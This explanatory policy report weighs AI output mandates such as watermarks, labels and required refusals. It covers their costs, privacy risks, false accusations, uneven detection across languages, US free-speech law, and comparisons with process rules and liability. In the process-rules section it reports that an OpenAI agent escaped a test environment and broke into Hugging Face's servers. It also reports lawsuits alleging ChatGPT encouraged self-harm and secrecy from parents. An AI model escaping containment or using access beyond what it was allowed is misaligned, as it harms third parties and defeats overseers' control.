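These product cases provide less support for relying on whistleblowers, since outside measurements and health research revealed the main problems. Whistleblowers could still be valuable for AI, because an employee can provide evidence of why a company changed a model or switched off a watermark, which outsiders can't get from measurements.

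Large penalties alone didn't deter Volkswagen. Automotive Powertrain Technology International's *Volkswagen facing crisis over emissions test software* reported that the company could be fined up to $37,000 per car, or about $18 billion for nearly half a million cars. But a company that saw a 5% chance of being caught would expect to pay an average of $1,850 per car, perhaps less than it saves by cheating. Better inspection strengthens the deterrent without raising the maximum fine, because it makes cheating more likely to be caught.

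Measurements from real-world use also need to affect compliance. Europe's meters have recorded a growing gap between plug-in hybrids' official and real-world emissions every year since 2021, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, yet carmakers still count the lower official emissions toward their targets. Díaz and colleagues propose tightening a carmaker's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap. An AI regulator could similarly base compliance on the rate measured in live use whenever it is reliably worse than the test result.

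## What do output mandates cost, and may the law compel them?

Companies spend money to comply with output mandates, and the mandates also harm other people through lost privacy, false accusations and detectors that work better in some languages than in others. In the United States, a mandate must satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

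### Computing, engineering and small firms

Adding a watermark takes little computing. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text slowed a model by less than 1%, and tests found little or no loss of quality. The detector, the testing and the staff who maintain them probably cost much more. No provider appears to have published what it spends on complying with the EU code or California's SB 942, so there is little evidence about whether compliance is expensive.

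Many of these costs are fixed, so they are a bigger burden for small companies. Suppose compliance costs €100,000 a year. A firm with a turnover of €1 million would spend 10% of it, and a firm with a turnover of €1 billion only 0.01%. Because the EU sets lower maximum fines for small companies, the smaller firm would face a fine of at most €30,000. It could therefore save money by ignoring the rule, unless a regulator also ordered it to change or withdraw its system.

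Bontcheva and colleagues included some relief for small companies in the EU code. A company that builds on another developer's model can use that developer's marking tools, test results and documentation. Small firms can also keep simpler compliance records and train fewer staff.

The detector is harder to provide cheaply. Even a start-up with 10,000 users must give researchers, journalists and civil society groups free and unlimited checks, so one university project could send it millions of pictures. The start-up could avoid the computing cost by publishing the detector as a program that people run on their own computers, but attackers could then test their attacks on their own copies.

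California's SB 942 requires a provider to revoke the licence of a business that disables the disclosure function, but many open-source licences are irrevocable. This conflict affects few open-source developers for now, because the law covers only systems with more than a million monthly users.

### Could a mark identify its user?

A mark needs to identify only the AI system, but California and India also require a unique identifier in the content. A provider that records which account goes with each identifier could trace a picture to a person, and a court or government could demand that record. Tracing might help the victim of a fake nude, but it could endanger someone who used AI to draw an anonymous cartoon of a president. Text watermarks carry a similar risk if a provider gives each customer a separate key.

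The EU code has several protections:

- Providers should keep private information out of the metadata that describes how content was made. If a user asks to add such information, or it is strictly necessary, data protection law applies.
- Providers must delete logged outputs as soon as the logs have served their purpose. The code creates no general duty to keep prompts, and logging must respect the confidentiality of journalists' sources.
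- A detection service may use submitted content only to check for marks, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards.

California similarly forbids providers to keep content submitted to a detector for longer than necessary.

These protections leave some gaps. A provider may keep "minimal data", such as traffic logs, for security reasons, and the code sets no time limit. Those logs could show which newsroom was checking documents and when. The code also doesn't specifically prohibit separate watermark keys for each customer, and it doesn't require an independent audit of keys or deletion. Data protection law would apply to a key that identified a person, but a regulator would first have to discover the key.

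### People wrongly accused

A low false-positive rate can still affect many people if they face repeated checks. Suppose a student submits 40 essays during a degree, writes all of them without AI, and the university runs each through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the chance falls to 0.4%. A standard for detectors used in schools would therefore need to set a much lower rate than a standard for detectors that researchers use only to estimate how common AI text is.

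The calculation covers only text without a watermark. A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it may submit watermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI raised a concern in 2024 that text watermarks would burden non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI to improve their writing. Forensic detectors' bias against non-native writers doesn't transfer directly to watermark detectors, which test for a key rather than simple vocabulary, but OpenAI's concern would apply even if the detector made no mistakes.

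Google's published detector reduces the risk somewhat by returning "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" and "unwatermarked". The EU code also lets anyone who runs a check download a signed record of the result, with a hash of the text and the time of the check. An accused student could use this record to show which text the university tested. But the record need not include the detector's error rate, and the code provides no right of appeal. A negative result would not prove the student's innocence either, since paraphrasing can remove a watermark.

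### Some languages get less protection

Most tests of text watermarks use English. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks in 11 languages on three families of open-weight models. When basic models continued the same sentences in each language, SynthID-Text's detector caught at least 99% of marked texts in every language. Results varied much more across languages when chatbots answered questions written by native speakers, which is closer to ordinary use. The table shows the share of marked texts that two of the detectors caught in this second test, using one cut-off for all languages.

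| Watermark and model | Average of 11 languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, Qwen | 94.1% | 79.2% |
| SynthID-Text, Mistral | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| Green list, Qwen | 68.9% | 51.0% |
| Green list, Mistral | 62.6% | 38.6% |
| Green list, Gemma | 38.9% | 22.2% |

The questions differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap. Detection also doesn't always work best in English. With one watermark in the first test, the detector caught 82% of Hindi texts but only 17% of English ones.

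Setting a separate cut-off for each language solves the problem for some watermarks. It raised one detector's average from zero to about 80%. It made almost no difference for SynthID-Text on Gemma, so the languages where that watermark is harder to detect seem to need a stronger signal or longer texts.

A shared cut-off can also hide false accusations in individual languages. If a company tests equal numbers of unmarked texts in 11 languages and reports an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the rate could be 11% in one language and zero in the other ten. The EU code requires providers to measure accuracy on content of varying "diversity", but doesn't explicitly require separate results for each language. The audit's 11 languages include only five of the EU's 24 official languages, none of them Slavic.

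### When may the government compel speech?

When a law requires a company to publish information, US courts usually treat it as a regulation of the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may apply, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When it usually applies | What the law must satisfy |
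|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate or restrict speech because of its content | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | Directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

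The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Most disclosure laws pass this test, and "made by AI" seems to be the kind of plain fact it covers.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required some pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion. The court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, partly because abortion is anything but an "uncontroversial" topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about what else is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have blocked cancer warnings about two chemicals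 because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The size of a required disclosure also affects whether the requirement is lawful. The Ninth Circuit rejected a warning that would have filled 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks, and said that an undue burden is enough to invalidate a requirement even if the notice is accurate and uncontroversial. A label like China's, with lettering at 5% of an image's shortest side, would be easier to defend on this ground.

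### California's cases

California's AB 2839 banned certain deceptive, digitally altered audio and video about elections. It exempted satire only with a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an AI version of her voice, sued along with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another creator.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections and punished only fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that it could have used narrower means, such as banning only false statements about when and where to vote, or allowing only harmed candidates to sue.

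California's expert argued that fakes spread too fast for anyone to correct them. This is the best argument for acting before harm occurs, but Judge Mendez was unconvinced, since the plaintiffs had evidence that crowdsourced fact-checking already worked at scale. California also compared its disclaimer to the disclosures that campaign finance law requires. Mendez replied that satire is creative work and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". On many videos, the required lettering would have filled the whole screen.

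The same judge struck down a second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). He relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so this ruling is weaker evidence about free speech. California appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

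Nobody appears to have sued over SB 942. The closest case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might still win, and the company appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports the law and argues that courts should be lenient with rules that give consumers accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten nearly any disclosure law.

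### Marks, labels and refusals raise different questions

A hidden mark is probably the easiest of the three to defend. It takes no space from the speaker's message, conveys facts about a commercial product, and reaches only people who check for it. In its usual setting, SynthID-Text draws words from the model's ordinary probabilities, which weakens the argument that a text watermark interferes with the choice of words. Opponents have a better argument if the mark can identify the user, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets. A legislature could answer that objection by requiring the mark to name only the AI system.

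Visible labels are harder to defend, and the difficulty depends largely on who has to display them. SB 942 requires providers to offer a visible label but lets users choose whether to include it, so the state doesn't force anyone to display one. A compulsory label on advertisements would probably face one of the two commercial tests, while the same label on political satire would face strict scrutiny. Experiments in which people took "AI-generated" to mean "false" could also weaken the state's case, since a company could argue that viewers don't understand the label as a neutral fact. The state could test clearer wording before making a label compulsory.

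A law that requires a model to refuse a request restricts speech instead of compelling it. The government has a strong case for such a law when the output would itself be illegal, as with child sexual abuse material. A ban on explaining how explosives work would be more open to legal challenge, because the same information is available in books. U.S. courts would almost certainly strike down rules like China's, which require refusals on political subjects. The law is unsettled, though. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

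Some states require companion chatbots to give crisis referrals, which also compels speech. Like the notice in *NIFLA*, these referrals direct people to a service that the speaker may not want to mention. But a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion, so a court would be more likely to uphold the requirement.

### The federal objection to state rules

State rules also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

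The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. In April xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and the department sought to join the case on xAI's side.

On 1 July, more than three months late, the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is based on the ban on deceptive business practices. If consumers expect accurate answers and a company secretly steers its model away from them, the company may be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to obey a state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as an example and argued that federal law overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the rules in question, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*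 (Sequeira, 2026).

The FTC weakens the theory by accepting that a company may avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. A company could then obey the state law and disclose that it does so, leaving little conflict to justify federal law overriding the state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object more fundamentally that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Supporters can reply that the FTC has always judged whether companies mislead their customers, but this reply is stronger for a false claim about a product's accuracy than for a disputed answer about history or politics.

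The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July. Even a final statement would be weak, since policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP. Courts would still have to decide whether federal law overrides a particular state law.

This objection applies poorly to marking and labelling laws, because a label leaves the answer unchanged and adds a true statement about its origin. A rule that made a chatbot withhold accurate information would fit the FTC's theory better.

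### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The federal government also sets a standard for outputs when it buys AI. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when people ask for facts and that are neutral, non-partisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these two principles into contracts.

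The order is incomplete as an output standard because it sets no common test or threshold for neutrality. It does name a property, a responsible vendor and a sanction, since a vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance may have to pay to remove its system. But it lets vendors comply partly through disclosure, for instance by publishing the standing instructions they give a model. An agency could test neutrality by asking matched questions about politicians from each party and comparing the answers, but someone would still have to decide which differences reflect bias rather than facts.

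Critics say the government contradicts itself by objecting when states shape AI outputs for ideological reasons while naming an ideology that its own suppliers must avoid. The government's best reply is that it is acting as a customer. A buyer can choose what it pays for, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract, but it must obey state law.

That reply has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A vendor that supplies a separate government version of its model can confine the neutrality terms to the contract. If it sells everyone the same model, the terms also affect the answers the public gets.

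## When do output standards beat the alternatives?

Whether an output standard is worth adopting depends partly on what else a government could do. It could regulate how companies work, make them pay for harm afterwards, or help people prove that content is genuine. Most research comparing these options covers older industries.

### The case for and against setting a result

The main argument for performance standards is that companies know their own products better than officials do. If a rule sets only the required result, each company can look for the cheapest way to reach it and switch when a better one appears. A law that required today's green-list watermark would need rewriting as soon as somebody invented an improvement.

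An output standard works only if someone can measure the result. Coglianese and Nash contrast a chimney, whose emissions a device can monitor continuously, with a nuclear power station, where meltdowns are too rare to serve as a measure of safety. Engineers have to use models to predict the risk of a rare disaster, and a company may choose assumptions that make its own design look safer. A participant in the workshop they summarise called this "legitimate self-delusion". Requiring a particular technique may be better when the danger is great and the technique is known to work well. Some small firms also prefer to be told what to do, because finding their own method costs money.

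Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, base the choice on how much it costs the government to measure the result and how similar the companies are, both to each other and over time. Cheap measurement favours a performance standard, while similar companies with stable technology favour a prescribed technique. If measurement is expensive and the companies vary, process rules have the best chance of working.

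By this test, output standards suit visible labels very well, since anyone can measure them. They suit image watermarks fairly well, provided the regulator has the detector and a common test. They are a bad fit for refusing to help with biological weapons, because a single failure could be catastrophic and attackers search for the exceptions. Prescribing a technique is also risky, because AI companies differ a lot and their technology changes quickly. The EU code reduces that risk by letting signatories substitute an equally good technique.

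Even a measurable goal can be too narrow. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) calls this "tunnel vision" and gives two examples. US regulators at first required medicine containers that children couldn't open, without testing whether adults could. Many adults struggled with the caps and then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators also tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed created new dangers for children and smaller adults. Regulators eventually remedied both problems with broader tests. Similarly, a minimum refusal or detection rate for AI needs a matching limit on wrongful refusals or false positives.

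Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, asks regulators to examine the alternatives to performance standards as carefully as the standards themselves, including how they would enforce each alternative. Coglianese doesn't conclude that regulators should avoid performance standards. The advice is reasonable, given the lack of comparative studies.

### New Zealand's leaking buildings

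The best-known warning comes from New Zealand, which replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the change was meant to help the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in construction. Builders could choose their own materials and methods as long as the building performed as required.

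Many of the new homes let in water. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives estimates of the repair bill from NZ$11.3 billion to NZ$33 billion, or 6% to 18% of the country's annual output. The higher figure assumes that 110,000 homes each cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace. In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) report that many people see the case as a classic example of how not to introduce performance-based regulation.

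The political scientist Peter May studied the case in 2003 and emphasised that, although the code gave builders freedom, the system did not reliably hold anyone responsible for the result. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities applied the code separately, with weak feedback between them, so evidence of a common fault could easily stay local. Insurance and lawsuits didn't make up for these weaknesses, because they failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks.

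In 2004, New Zealand replaced its failed regime with a more conservative one that was still performance-based, rather than returning to its old system, according to the thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. The case is therefore better evidence against weak supervision than against performance standards themselves.

Watermark rules have a similar weakness. A poor watermark may go unnoticed until somebody needs to check a disputed text, just as a leak may not show until years after a builder has finished. Under the EU code, each provider tests its own marks, and national authorities supervise many of the systems separately. If students in several countries were wrongly accused because of the same faulty detector, each university might treat its case as an isolated mistake. A shared register of detection errors would make it easier to see that the cases were connected.

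### Process rules

Process rules can deal with dangers that an inspector can't detect in the finished product. Coglianese and Lazer describe how US meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which rarely revealed harmful bacteria. Since 1996 the government has required meat companies to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they do when something goes wrong.

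California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies a similar idea to the developers of the most powerful AI models by requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking, asks the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

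These rules can cover decisions that never appear in an output, such as how securely a company tests a model before release. They can also cover harms that nobody has a good test for yet. An output standard for published pictures or chatbot answers covers neither.

A company can write a plan without becoming safer. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans or show them to the public. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to implement costly plans that serve the public interest unless the regulator can make them take its goals seriously.

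A process rule can also have a gap in its definitions. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law makes a loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury, which this one apparently did not. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying. The gap therefore comes more from the wording legislators chose than from a general limit of process rules. No marking or labelling rule would have covered the break-in either.

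### Liability after harm

Lawsuits can address conduct that no specific rule covers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the same break-in, calling the company's practices a "public nuisance", a broad legal term for conduct that endangers the public. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

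Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws that were not written for AI. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona's alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

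A test of single answers would probably miss much of the alleged harm, because it develops during long conversations with vulnerable people. In a lawsuit, a court can examine the whole history and force the company to hand over internal documents. Such documents matter for claims like those in Florida's earlier suit. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings.

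Liability usually starts after somebody has been hurt, and it also works poorly when the harm is spread thinly. A fake picture may slightly mislead a million people, none of whom has lost enough to sue. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes inadequate for problems such as pollution, which also spread harm across many people.

The outcome of a lawsuit may also bind only one company. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms. The settlement included new protections, which Levy reports did not apply to the rest of the industry, although Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI now makes the same argument in its own defence, saying policies should cover every AI company.

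Liability can also produce output standards. The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and some want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who ordered such changes would need a way to check compliance and face the same measurement problems as a regulator.

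### Proving that something is genuine

Honest people can sign genuine content as an alternative to marking AI content. Cameras can do this automatically, and a news organisation can sign the version it publishes. Signing doesn't need cooperation from the person making a fake, so it helps even against fakes from open-weight models and companies that ignore the law.

Signing pictures works best when the viewer expects a signature. An editor could refuse unsigned pictures from the newspaper's own photographers, because the newspaper can give all of them suitable cameras. The same policy would be unfair to a witness with an old phone. Most existing photographs have no signature, so treating unsigned pictures as fake would reject a huge amount of genuine evidence. Platforms that discard metadata would make this worse.

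A signature can also put people at risk. A protester who films police violence may need to prove that the video is real without revealing whose phone recorded it. A signing system therefore has to keep proof that a device recorded something separate from the identity of the device's owner.

Camera signatures identify photographs and marks on AI outputs identify generated content, and the two can be used together. If a picture has neither, its origin remains unknown, and such pictures will probably be the largest category for many years.

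### One fraudulent phone call

Suppose a fraudster copies a woman's voice from an online video, calls her father from what appears to be her number and says she needs money after an accident. The father has a few minutes to decide whether to send it.

| Measure | What it could have done | When it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark rule | Let a phone warn the father, or help police trace the voice software afterwards | The software added no mark, the call destroyed it, or nobody checked |
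| Process rule | Made the voice-cloning company confirm that the woman consented | The fraudster used a downloaded model or got past the check |
| Liability | Given the company a reason to prevent fraud, and perhaps repaid the father | Nobody could identify the fraudster or the software |
| Caller authentication | Revealed that the number was false | The signature was lost, or the fraudster used a properly rented number |

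The watermark rule works only if the fraudster uses a service that marks its output, the mark survives the phone network, and the father's phone or phone company checks for it during the call. If half of fraudsters used such services, 60% of marks survived and one phone in five checked for them, the father would get a warning in only 6% of cases. These figures are invented, but each condition lowers the chance of a warning. The EU code requires providers to supply a detector but doesn't require phone companies to use it.

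A warning might not help much anyway, because an AI mark doesn't show that a call is fraudulent. Many businesses answer calls with AI, and someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a synthetic copy of their own voice. The mark could be more useful afterward. If the father had recorded the call, police might learn from the mark which company's system made the voice and ask that company for its account records.

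A process rule could act earlier, for example by requiring a voice-cloning company to have the speaker read out a random sentence. A fraudster with only an old video would find that harder to supply. But SB 53 wouldn't require this check, because it deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. A rule aimed at voice cloning would need to specify how good the consent check must be. Otherwise a company could just have users tick a box, as the nudifier sites did.

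The threat of liability might lead the company to add a consent check before a rule requires one. But to win compensation, the father would have to show which software the fraudster used and that better safeguards would probably have prevented the loss. A surviving watermark could identify the software, so an output standard can make liability work better even when it doesn't prevent the harm.

Caller authentication works regardless of how the fraudster made the voice. It could stop the false number from looking trustworthy, but it doesn't verify the speaker, so a fraudster calling from a properly rented number could still claim that the daughter had borrowed a phone. The father's best defence would be to hang up and call her usual number. This also works by confirming who is genuine, so he wouldn't need to detect a fake voice.

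A watermark rule is a weak first defence against this kind of fraud, though it could provide useful evidence. It would work better for AI voices in videos that people casually share on large platforms.

### Designing a better output standard

Supporters of output standards have proposed several ways to make them stricter without demanding the impossible. The evidence for these proposals is uneven and comes mainly from simulations and other industries.

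One option is to tie each detection threshold to a stated false-positive rate. For example, a rule could require a detector to find 80% of marked 400-token texts after a specified set of edits, while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of unmarked texts. US railway rules already require both a technique and a result. According to Coglianese and Nash, they require train carriages to have sections that absorb crash force, and they also set how much force the carriage must absorb. The EU code similarly requires a technique but does not set the result it must achieve.

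Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that a detector can come close to error limits chosen in advance. They aimed for 1% false attributions and 10% false exclusions. Across six groups of texts, false attributions averaged 0.86% to 1.05% and false exclusions averaged 9.4% to 10%. But with sets of 500 comparison texts of each kind, the false-attribution rate typically varied by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points between sets. A provider that aimed for exactly 1% would therefore often exceed it, so a standard should require a safety margin. No regulator appears to have tried such a threshold on a text watermark in public use.

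Strict limits also take more work to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of false flags is below 0.01%, an inspector needs to test about 30,000 unmarked texts and find no false flags. The calculation is the same as for refusal tests, and each language needs a separate sample.

A regulator that doesn't know what companies can achieve could begin with a modest threshold and raise it on dates announced in advance. Coglianese and Nash distinguish thresholds based on what known technology can do from thresholds based on how much risk is acceptable. Staged targets can start with the first kind and move towards the second. Experience with them is mixed. European limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions became tighter over time, but much of the reported reduction in emissions didn't actually happen. California's microstamping law shows that requiring a new technology by law may not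 produce it if manufacturers can keep selling their old products. No law has yet set a threshold for AI detection, so there is no evidence on how staged targets would work there.

Independent laboratories could check providers' figures. Delbianco and colleagues suggest giving an independent assessor information that would be unsafe to publish. University researchers discovered Volkswagen's cheating, which supports outside testing, but they were not working for Volkswagen. A laboratory that the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer mention that the US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with private auditors for its rules on chemical accidents, including engineers who work for insurers. An insurer has a better incentive because it may have to pay for an accident. For watermarks, a regulator could get a similar benefit by choosing the laboratory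 itself and charging the provider a fixed fee. No study appears to have compared these arrangements for AI.

Sampling after release has the best support, because road tests and fuel meters revealed problems that laboratory tests on new cars had missed. Such sampling is even more important for AI, since a provider can change a model overnight. Delbianco and colleagues want providers to monitor detection scores, reports of false attribution and changes to the model, and to recalibrate the detector after any important change. A regulator that sampled outputs would also catch a provider that failed to report a change.

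The last proposal, from Delbianco and colleagues, is to put an expiry date on each detector's certificate so that nobody could rely indefinitely on an old test. No one has tested expiry dates for watermark rules, but cigarette testing suggests why they might help. The US Federal Trade Commission kept its guidance on tar figures for 42 years, and a fixed date would have forced an earlier decision.

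Expiry dates also carry a risk, because companies could lobby against a replacement and wait for the rule to lapse. It would be safer to let the certificate and the numerical threshold expire but keep the duty to mark outputs in force. If officials missed the deadline for setting a new threshold, the old one could continue for a limited time, and providers would still have to pass a fresh test.
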